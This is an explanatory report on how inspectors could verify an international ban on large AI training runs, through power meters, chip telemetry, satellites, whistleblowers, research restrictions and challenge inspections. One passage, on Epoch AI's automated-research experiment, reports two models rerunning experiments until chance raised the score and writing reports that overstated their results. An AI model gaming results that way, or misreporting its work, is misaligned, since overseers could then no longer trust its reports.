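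Whether that slowdown deters anyone depends on the size of the site and the run. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 5 to 10 hours instead of 2.8. The owner might well accept the delay, and inspectors would have less than a day of readings. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 110 to 210 days instead of 58, giving inspectors months to notice it.

False alarms also have to be rare enough for inspectors to follow up. If 500 sites each produced a verdict every five minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 1,440 false alarms a day. With one verdict per site per day and a 0.1% rate, there would be one every two days on average, which inspectors could manage.

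Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They simulated a site where one job took 90% of the power used for AI, so their figures do not apply to a run that uses a small part of a large site. The meter also responds to any work with a steady cycle, including some unrelated to training. Temperature readings would add little, because heat follows power after a delay, but they could help inspectors detect tampering with a power meter.

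### Stored snapshots and re-running declared work

Physical measurements suggest what kind of work is going on. To confirm that a particular job happened as declared, inspectors can repeat part of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the original scheme for doing this with large training runs.

Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random and collect each snapshot's fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The developer must supply the transcript that accounts for each snapshot. Inspectors and the developer then rerun part of the training at a secure facility and check that it produces the weights in the snapshot.

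The scheme also works for inference, where the weights do not change. Every snapshot from a chip that only runs a permitted model should match part of that model. If a fingerprint matches nothing on the approved list, the owner has to explain where the weights came from.

Repeating part of a training run to check it can take little hardware. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP consists of 100,000 equal steps, each step takes 10¹⁹ FLOP. Twenty-four H100s, which have enough memory to train a model with 100 billion parameters, could repeat one step in about seven minutes. Inspectors also need to check only a small sample. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up about 12% of a day's capacity. If the owner covered it with false records, and inspectors checked 24 randomly chosen pieces of that day's declared work, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.88²⁴) of picking at least one false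 piece.

This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record, which is the hard part. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors have to allow for small rounding differences even in honest records. The scheme also requires that nobody can, with little compute, invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. Shavit treats this as a research problem, and Baker and colleagues still list tests for such forgeries as an open problem.

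Both governments would also have to trust the facility where the work is repeated, since the developer's data and model would pass through it. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Repeating the work also can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to add up the confirmed jobs and compare the total with the site's capacity. Power readings can help them estimate how much computation took place.

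### Mechanisms on the chip

Shavit's snapshots depend on the chip keeping an accurate record. Nvidia chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and data transfers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software recognised training with 98.2% accuracy but wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At a site with 100,000 chips doing inference, inspectors who judged every chip separately would get about 3,000 false alarms.

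Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software in response. On the hardest disguises that were new to the software, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%, and the low end is no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question. The software did much better with several chips working together, detecting at least 99.6% of the runs. That is encouraging because large runs need many chips, though the biggest test used only eight.

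All of this assumes that the readings are true, but an owner who controls the machine can falsify them. Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that do not depend on trusting the chip or the computer it sits in. They measure how quickly a chip responds to tasks that make particular demands on its processor and memory, which indicates whether it is busy. This is a fallback for sites where the built-in readings are useless, but showing that a chip is busy does not establish that it is training.

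A more secure chip could start up only with approved software and sign a record of everything it ran. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work, but they also see severe problems. Chinese and American officials would have to trust chips designed in each other's countries, and owners might have to replace older chips that lack the features.

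One way round this is to attach a second, secure processor to an existing AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Governments could also require chips that can do inference but not training. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper mentions existing chips that specialise in inference, such as Groq's, but warns that a determined government might still be able to train on them. A treaty would need chips designed to prevent training, and these would not stop anyone from training on the millions of ordinary chips already in use.

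### Why Baker and colleagues want six layers

No method is ready to verify a treaty on its own. Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research institute RAND, propose six layers of verification, each meant to detect a violation without the others.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Most complete view of the chip's work | Governments distrust foreign suppliers |
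| Network taps | Fit existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Fit existing chips | Need trusted clusters and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready | Depend on how loyal staff are to a cheat |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Hard to prove findings to others |

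They argue that the layers have different weak points. A government that can falsify its chip records must still keep its engineers quiet, and even if it does, a power meter outside the fence can still measure the site's electricity use. If three layers each missed one in five violations, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss the same violation less than 1% of the time.

Some of these failures could share a cause, however. Bandwidth caps and power meters both depend on large numbers of chips training in step, so a change in how developers train could weaken both at once. Network taps and re-running both need a secure cluster, so a side that compromised the cluster could defeat both. The human layers do not depend on any particular way of training, which makes them more valuable than their simplicity suggests.

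Baker and colleagues also focused on larger violations than the MIRI drafters do. They set out to oversee work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At 50% utilisation, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI prohibition threshold. A system that fully met Baker and colleagues' aims might still miss a run that the treaty forbids.

The 2026 experiments are a start on the technical layers, but their scale is tiny. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested four, Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight, and Kimpson and colleagues relied on simulation. An obvious and fairly cheap next step would be for a company or public research centre to let several teams install their equipment at a working site with thousands of chips, and then try to hide training runs from them. Until somebody does that, inspectors would need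 the right to read code and talk to the people who run it.

### Whether permitted inference is harmless

Everything so far assumes that inspectors only need to find training, but the MIRI draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient and so weaken the limit on training. The draft lets people keep using existing models because its drafters think those models are not yet dangerous enough to forbid. AI systems now do part of AI research by inference, so a meter that separates training from inference would not reveal when they are being used for restricted research.

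OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to assign.

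EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the agents an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

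*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much harder test, in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and asked them to invent a new post-training technique. The target was the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After allowing for Sol's slower training, Epoch AI found that it had achieved 15% of that gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Newer models, which had probably learned about the human technique in training, still did not match it.

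AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It accepts that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but argues that such tasks make up only a narrow part of research.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's because the tasks differed. OpenAI's researchers gave their agents separate tasks of a few hours each, while Epoch AI set one large goal and left the model to find an idea, run the experiments and analyse the results. A secret research group under a ban would also have people to assign tasks, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide to what it could gain from agents. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that the group would still need good researchers, and that a government could not yet replace them by buying more inference.

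The gain to such a group could be considerable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, the kind of work that allows more training within a limit on computation. METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, which The Rundown AI also describes, METR found that the company's models had improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

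The ban's limit on training would slow the group down, but perhaps not by much. If Epoch AI's 3,000 hours were on H100s at 50% utilisation, they would amount to about 10²² FLOP, the monitoring threshold for a single run. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run the whole experiment in eight days, and each training run would be well below the threshold. The limit would make it harder for agents to test ideas that help only in large runs.

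Treating permitted inference as harmless would therefore be unwise. Success rates at OpenAI doubled in seven months, and the treaty would allow any model that existed when it took effect. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that international agreements might later have to focus on inference or post-training. It is fair to expect slower progress than today, because Epoch AI's models failed badly and a ban would stop new models from arriving, but better tools and prompts could still make the old ones more useful.

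### What checking inference would add

The least intrusive check is to identify which model is running. Inspectors could compare fingerprints of the weights in memory with a list of approved models, without reading anyone's conversations. The list could exclude the strongest research agents or allow them only at certain sites. But the models that write ordinary software can also write training code, so a list strict enough to stop illicit research would take useful tools away from everybody.

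To check what a permitted model is doing, inspectors would need its inputs and outputs. Storing them would be manageable. A site with 100,000 chips would produce about 170 terabytes of text a day if each chip handled 10,000 tokens a second, which is near the top of the range. Inspectors would also need extra chips to re-run a sample and confirm that the records were genuine. Repeating 1% of the world's inference would take about 200,000 of the world's 20 million leading AI chips, which would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, though much smaller samples would probably be enough.

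People could read only a tiny fraction of the tokens that researchers' agents use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. If tokens cost an average of $10 per million, that is 240 million tokens. Someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour for eight hours a day would need 1,500 days to read one day's tokens. The volume is also growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its growth rate on the value of the researchers' usage at list prices.

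Another model would have to read the conversations and pass suspicious ones to people. A model with a hundredth of the main model's parameters would add around 1% to the computation, but it would make mistakes. If a site handled 10 million conversations a day and the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 10,000 innocent conversations to review each day. Many would be hard to judge, because a request to speed up code could serve a permitted product or a forbidden training run.

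The loss of privacy would be more serious than the cost. Those conversations include medical questions, legal advice, company secrets and the work of government officials. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors access to them, and a system that reads everyone's conversations for signs of forbidden research could easily look for signs of dissent too. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and they favour technology that keeps the data confidential. Both governments might vet the monitoring software and run it on sealed machines that report only suspected violations. The inspectors would then have to decide how much of a conversation they could see before making an accusation.

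Even then, the checks would cover only registered chips. An owner may keep up to 16 H100s without inspection. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, at one byte per parameter. Governments could close part of this gap by lowering the 16-chip limit, or by stopping companies from releasing the weights of stronger models before the treaty starts.

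## Searching for undeclared sites and hidden work

Power meters, network taps and code reviews work only at sites that inspectors know about. To find others, inspectors have to look for what a large group of chips needs, such as electricity, cooling, suppliers and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of a ban to fail as the permitted amount of computation shrinks. A smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, so inspectors have more buildings to rule out.

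### What a hidden data centre looks like from outside

One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and a few hundred thousand draw as much as a small city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. The table lists Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard it is to find sites of each size, alongside the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

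| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Estimate in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Transmission lines, a substation, a large cooling plant, heat | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Probably findable by intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Unclear |
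| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | Nothing distinctive, and it fits in a 12-metre container | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | About 20 kW | Two servers in a room | Challenging |

Satellite photographs can reveal a site with 10,000 H100 chips because its cooling equipment is too large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to investigate. A site with 1,000 chips can use ordinary air-cooled chillers, which do not stand out in a satellite photograph.

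Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The figure will also change as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and cooling rather than computation. A 10-megawatt hall filled with Nvidia's B200 chips would hold about 14,000 H100-equivalents. This is one reason the draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

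Even a site with 10,000 chips is far too large to overlook under a ban like MIRI's, since 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibition threshold in 12 days. Inspectors who relied on satellites could miss a site of that size.

### What Epoch AI could tell about Horinger

The best public test of remote detection is a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, is based on commercial satellite images and public documents.

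The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone had few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated that these buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Some images also showed that buildings were in use, because vapour hung over a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around some fans indicated that they were turning.

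The photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened. They then estimated that the three working buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 36,000 and 141,000.

Horinger supports the claim that a site of around 100,000 chips is hard to hide, although Huawei was not trying to hide it and its own documents helped analysts. But the estimate is too rough to check a declaration. If China declared 40,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and kept 80,000 there, both figures would fall within the estimate's range. Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to go, but they still have to count the chips on site.

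Finding one large site also does not mean that most of them have been found. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's leading AI chips, though Epoch AI has traced far more of those chips to an owner. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Governments have spies and better satellites, but a register that started from public knowledge would have large gaps at first.

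All this concerns sites that nobody has disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government making a real effort could perhaps conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

### Ten methods and who has to allow them

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods that inspectors could use, without claiming that the list is complete, and groups them by whose cooperation they need. Koopmanschap and Barten sort methods by whether they find hidden chips, keep track of new ones or check what known chips are doing. Combining the two schemes shows where the gaps are.

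| Cooperation needed | Find hidden chips | Track new chips | Check known sites and developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from the suspect | Remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers | Customs data, financial intelligence | |
| Access granted by the suspect | | Inspections of chip factories | Inspections of data centres and AI developers |
| Rules about hardware | | Chip location tracking | Automatic reports from chips |

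All three methods for finding hidden chips work even if the suspected government refuses to cooperate. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on known sites than on hidden ones. Their review even lists challenge inspections among the ways to check known sites, although inspectors would need them mainly for undeclared sites under the MIRI draft.

Energy monitoring is most useful for large sites. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, whereas an office or a shop uses much less at night. Refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so investigators would have to rule them out. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination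 plants, which use enough power to hide the consumption of a large data centre.

Searching for undeclared data centres by their electricity use is manageable at 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size or larger worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. A 0.1-megawatt site doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Utilities also hold the detailed records, so a foreign government would need their help or a spy to get them.

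Purchases can also reveal hidden sites. Customs officers can look for a surge of chips into a region whose declared sites don't need them, and banks can flag large payments for specialised hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check who is really buying exported weapons, before and after shipment. When fewer than about 100 chips are involved, Scher and colleagues expect domestic police to rely heavily on black-market monitoring and sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. They doubt that one country could run stings in another, because of objections about sovereignty.

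### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could try to avoid needing a large site by linking many small clusters over the internet. The draft forbids this, because it counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are. But it would be hard to prove that the clusters were working together, because an inspector who found one of them would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection with the others.

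MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the original draft dealt with this threat insufficiently. The article summarises a forthcoming report that uses a purpose-built simulator to predict how well distributed networks would train a model. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. A site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, now falls under the rules even if its chips are slow. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and increases the number of sites needed fivefold, to tens of thousands.

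Those figures are predictions, extrapolated by the simulator from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. The experiments show that distributed training works at a modest scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft's monitoring threshold and 6% of its prohibition threshold. The methods have probably improved since then. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the developments that will make any given limit harder to enforce.

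The chance of detecting hidden sites depends more on their number than on their size, because each one needs chips missing from the register, a supplier, a power connection and visits from a technician for setup and repairs. MIRI adds that inspecting one site might reveal evidence linking it to the others, even if the operator had tried to disguise the traffic between them.

Suppose each site has a small chance p of being exposed during the run, independently of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one of n sites is then:

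1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a secret network had 20,000 sites and each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being found, there would be an 86% chance of finding at least one. MIRI therefore has good grounds for thinking that a network that large would be very unlikely to stay secret, provided that the first discovery leads to others.

But a developer needs far fewer sites to break the draft's own limit. Since 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, eight such clusters would take three months if linking them caused no slowdown. If slow connections wasted half of the computation, it would take 16 clusters to finish in the same time. If each cluster had a 1% chance of being exposed, inspectors would have only a 15% chance of finding any of them. MIRI's argument applies much better to a secret attempt to match today's largest models than to a run just above the prohibition threshold. To find a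 small network, inspectors would depend on an accurate chip register and on someone disclosing it.

### Whistleblowers and asylum

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding clusters of every size down to 16 chips, whereas they rate satellites as no help for finding clusters of 100 chips. People who work on a secret project may be afraid of what they are building, so the draft tries to make it safer for them to speak up.

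The treaty protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and associates who help them or are at risk. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison them, and nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to silence them. Punishing a whistleblower breaches the treaty. The inspectorate keeps a confidential channel that accepts anonymous reports, and member governments offer asylum and safe passage to those who need to leave their country.

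Nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments, but there are precedents for offering them asylum. A 1949 US law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle there with their families, and a 1992 law set aside 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think the Refugee Convention might need an amendment to make clear that reporting on AI is grounds for protection.

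The number of people who know about a project matters in the same way as the number of sites. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government that runs a small project with carefully chosen staff could keep it secret for years. Such a project will need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the work.

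Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could physically or digitally stop its staff from contacting inspectors. They suggest that inspectors hold regular interviews in person, so that staff don't have to contact them first. The interviews would also protect informants, because a technician interviewed every six months like everyone else attracts less suspicion than one who asks for a meeting. They would not help staff at a site that inspectors don't know about.

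Governments could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their evidence. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million after it agreed to pay $415 million. Scher and colleagues leave payments out of their text, because governments may see them as bribing citizens to betray their country. Large payments would also attract false accusations, and inspectors would have very few inspections to spare for checking them.

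### Checking a ban on research

A hidden research group may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Article VIII of the draft nevertheless restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training across scattered sites or evading the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

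Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the inspectorate would classify restricted research as either "banned" or "controlled", which means it may continue under monitoring. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, subject to the Executive Council's veto.

Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what was forbidden and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people to report a forbidden technique they had found by accident while working on something else. This is sensible, because somebody making a medical model run faster could easily find a method that works for any model. Without a safe way to report it, that person would have to choose between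 hiding the discovery and confessing to a crime.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. An interviewee's own government could sit in. The American and Chinese officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

How practical interviews are depends on how many people they have to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take 20 interviews every working day, a modest task for two governments. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take 280 a day. Millions more people have basic technical knowledge of AI, far too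 many to interview.

Tracking where well-known researchers work could reveal a secret project if several of them left their posts at the same time and nobody could say where they had gone. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this probably meant a bomb project. Under a research ban, this clue would be weaker, because law-abiding researchers would have stopped publishing too.

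It would help to give former AI researchers other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for keeping track of experts and making illegal work less tempting.

**Reading the work logs.** AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, a more thorough check than interviews, which depend on what people choose to say. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already record much of this, including employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers. Inspectors could use AI to search the records, then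 question people about anything odd.

Access to a known company's code, chip-use records and internal messages would be much better than an annual interview for catching forbidden research there. An engineer who tested a new training method would leave code, a record of the chips used and probably some messages to colleagues. OpenAI's current outside assessors have far less access and can't read its internal messages.

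One objection is that China and the United States would learn each other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of these through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. Even if that is true, the objection is stronger under a ban than under the slowdown AI Frontiers discusses, because an inspector who finds a forbidden method for training models with a tenth of the computation also learns how to use it. The inspectorate would need strict rules about what information such inspectors could take home, and each government would worry about whether the other's inspectors followed them.

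Whole-lab inspection also can't find hidden laboratories, so they have to be found by other means. According to AI Frontiers, chip sales, satellite images and electricity records would reveal any large one. That is plausible for a project with 100,000 chips. But a few people with ordinary hardware might find a way to build AI that needs far less computation, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could miss them. For that kind of work, a ban relies mostly on researchers' willingness to obey the law. Most of them want to keep a respectable job, so making the research illegal, unfunded and unpublishable would stop much of it, but not work that a government wanted done.

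### Challenge inspections

Inspectors have to enter a building to check a tip or a satellite image that points to it. Article X of the draft lets any member government request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. If the Executive Council approves, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, other governments may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accusing and the accused government must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

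A day's warning would help a site hide data more than hardware. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which nobody could sneak past a watched gate, but staff could erase the records of a training run in minutes. Inspectors can therefore establish whether a building contains undeclared chips much more reliably than what the chips have been used for. Finding the chips will often be enough, since an undeclared cluster is itself a violation.

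**How many inspections are enough?** In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not results from seismology. The Soviet government also had to consider how much foreign inspectors might see. The two sides disagreed on other points too, including how inspectors should proceed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

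Scher and colleagues give no derivation for their figure of 20 visits a year either. Whether it is enough depends on how well intelligence agencies can narrow down the list of suspected sites. Suppose one hidden site is among the suspicious buildings and inspectors choose 20 at random. They have a 50% chance of finding it that year if there are 40 buildings, and a 1% chance if there are 2,000. Satellites and power records could plausibly produce a short list of sites with 10,000 chips or more. For sites with 1,000, the list would include hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 20 visits would cover only a small fraction of it.

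A fixed annual quota can also run out. If a government used its last inspection in October, the other side would know it was safe from inspection until January, long enough for a forbidden run. Governments would have to keep a few visits in reserve, leaving even fewer for ordinary suspicions.

Negotiators might escape such an argument with a compromise like the one in 1963, limiting the ban to what they can detect without site visits. They could, for instance, leave clusters below 10,000 chips unregulated. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries, and the test ban shows how a lack of verification can narrow it. But an AI treaty with this exemption would be much weaker than the test ban, because 10,000 unmonitored H100s can reach the prohibition threshold in 28 hours.

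Daley adds that better technology may not end the dispute. If inspectors use AI to get more out of the same records, they will detect more violations, but they will also learn more about matters outside their remit, which gives the host a reason to offer less access.

The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a challenge inspection of itself or an ally. Either country can also refuse to approve the inspectors. MIRI's article on distributed training describes American and Chinese officials making random inspections, but the draft's provision on challenge inspections requires both credible information and consent.

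This defeats much of the purpose of challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues call a critical function because each side has to believe that the other would catch it cheating. As the article stands, the inspections would work against smaller countries and against a company that its own government did not want to protect, but not against a secret project run by Washington or Beijing, which is what most worries the other.

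The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A two-member council couldn't use this rule because neither member would be allowed to vote. Negotiators could instead let every request proceed unless the Director-General rejects it as frivolous. They could also let each side use its inspection quota without needing approval. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, gave each side the right to make up to 18 such inspections a year, although only at declared bases.

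Even a right to inspect does not guarantee entry. In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after it received American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal still gave other governments some evidence that it was hiding something, because a country with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. A veto in the Executive Council would be similar evidence, though Washington or Beijing could always say, sometimes truthfully, that it was protecting a military secret.

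The chemical treaty's challenge clause has a more discouraging record. By 2025, 28 years after the Convention took force, no member had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States had publicly accused Russia, Syria and Iran of breaking the treaty. A request is a serious accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. Hosts also have several days to prepare, because the Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

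The draft's 24-hour deadline deals with the delay but not with the reluctance to accuse. One remedy would be to require each side to use at least, say, ten of its 20 inspections every year, whether or not it suspected anything. Requests would then be routine, and a government could include a site it was worried about without revealing why. Inspectors would usually find an ordinary warehouse, but they would get some practice, and both governments would get used to admitting them.

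## From an anomaly to a finding, and what the public is told

Inspectors who watch many sites will keep finding things they can't immediately explain, such as an odd power reading, a chip count that is off by three, or a tip from a former employee. Someone has to decide which of these anomalies are breaches of the ban and what to do about them.

Suppose the power meter at a declared site with 10,000 H100s records the steady pulse of a training run for six hours one night, although the owner has declared only inference. Inspectors first check the meter, since a fault or tampering could produce the same reading. They then ask the operator for an explanation. Perhaps technicians were testing new power supplies with an artificial load and have the work order to prove it. If the explanation doesn't fit, inspectors visit the site, compare the logs with the camera pictures, re-run some of the declared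 jobs and question the night-shift staff one at a time.

They then write a technical finding, for example that the chips performed about 2 × 10²³ operations that no declared job accounts for, and that these were probably training. How serious this is under the MIRI draft treaty depends on whether the chips were training an old model or a new one. The treaty forbids that much further training of an old model, but for a new model the offence would be failing to declare the run and get approval. The logs may not show whether the owner was careless or running a secret project. Governments have to make that judgement and choose a response.

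### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites every month with a method that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. They run 12,000 tests a year and get about 120 false alarms. If one test in a thousand, or 12 a year, takes place during a real breach, and the method catches 90% of these, it raises about 11 true alarms. Only about 8% of the year's 131 alarms are then real.

The general formula is:

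share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of tests that take place during a breach, s is the share of breaches the method catches, and f is its false-alarm rate.

Inspectors can raise the share of alarms that are real above 8% by applying a second test to the sites that the first one flags. If the second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 10 of the 11 real breaches and only one of the 120 false alarms, so about 89% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the two tests together miss 19% of breaches, compared with 10% for the first test alone.

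Twelve breaches a year is a pessimistic assumption, since a treaty that somebody broke every month would probably not last. If breaches are rarer, inspectors need more confirmation before they can trust an alarm.

| Real breaches per year | Alarms that are real after one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.12 (one in about eight years) | 0.09% | 7% | 88% |

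If all three tests in a row had to confirm a breach, inspectors would miss 27% of breaches, so they should not close a file just because one test fails to confirm the others.

An alarm is more likely to be real at a site that inspectors already have reason to suspect. If a whistleblower has already reported a site and inspectors think there is a one-in-20 chance that the report is true, a single alarm there is 83% likely to be real.

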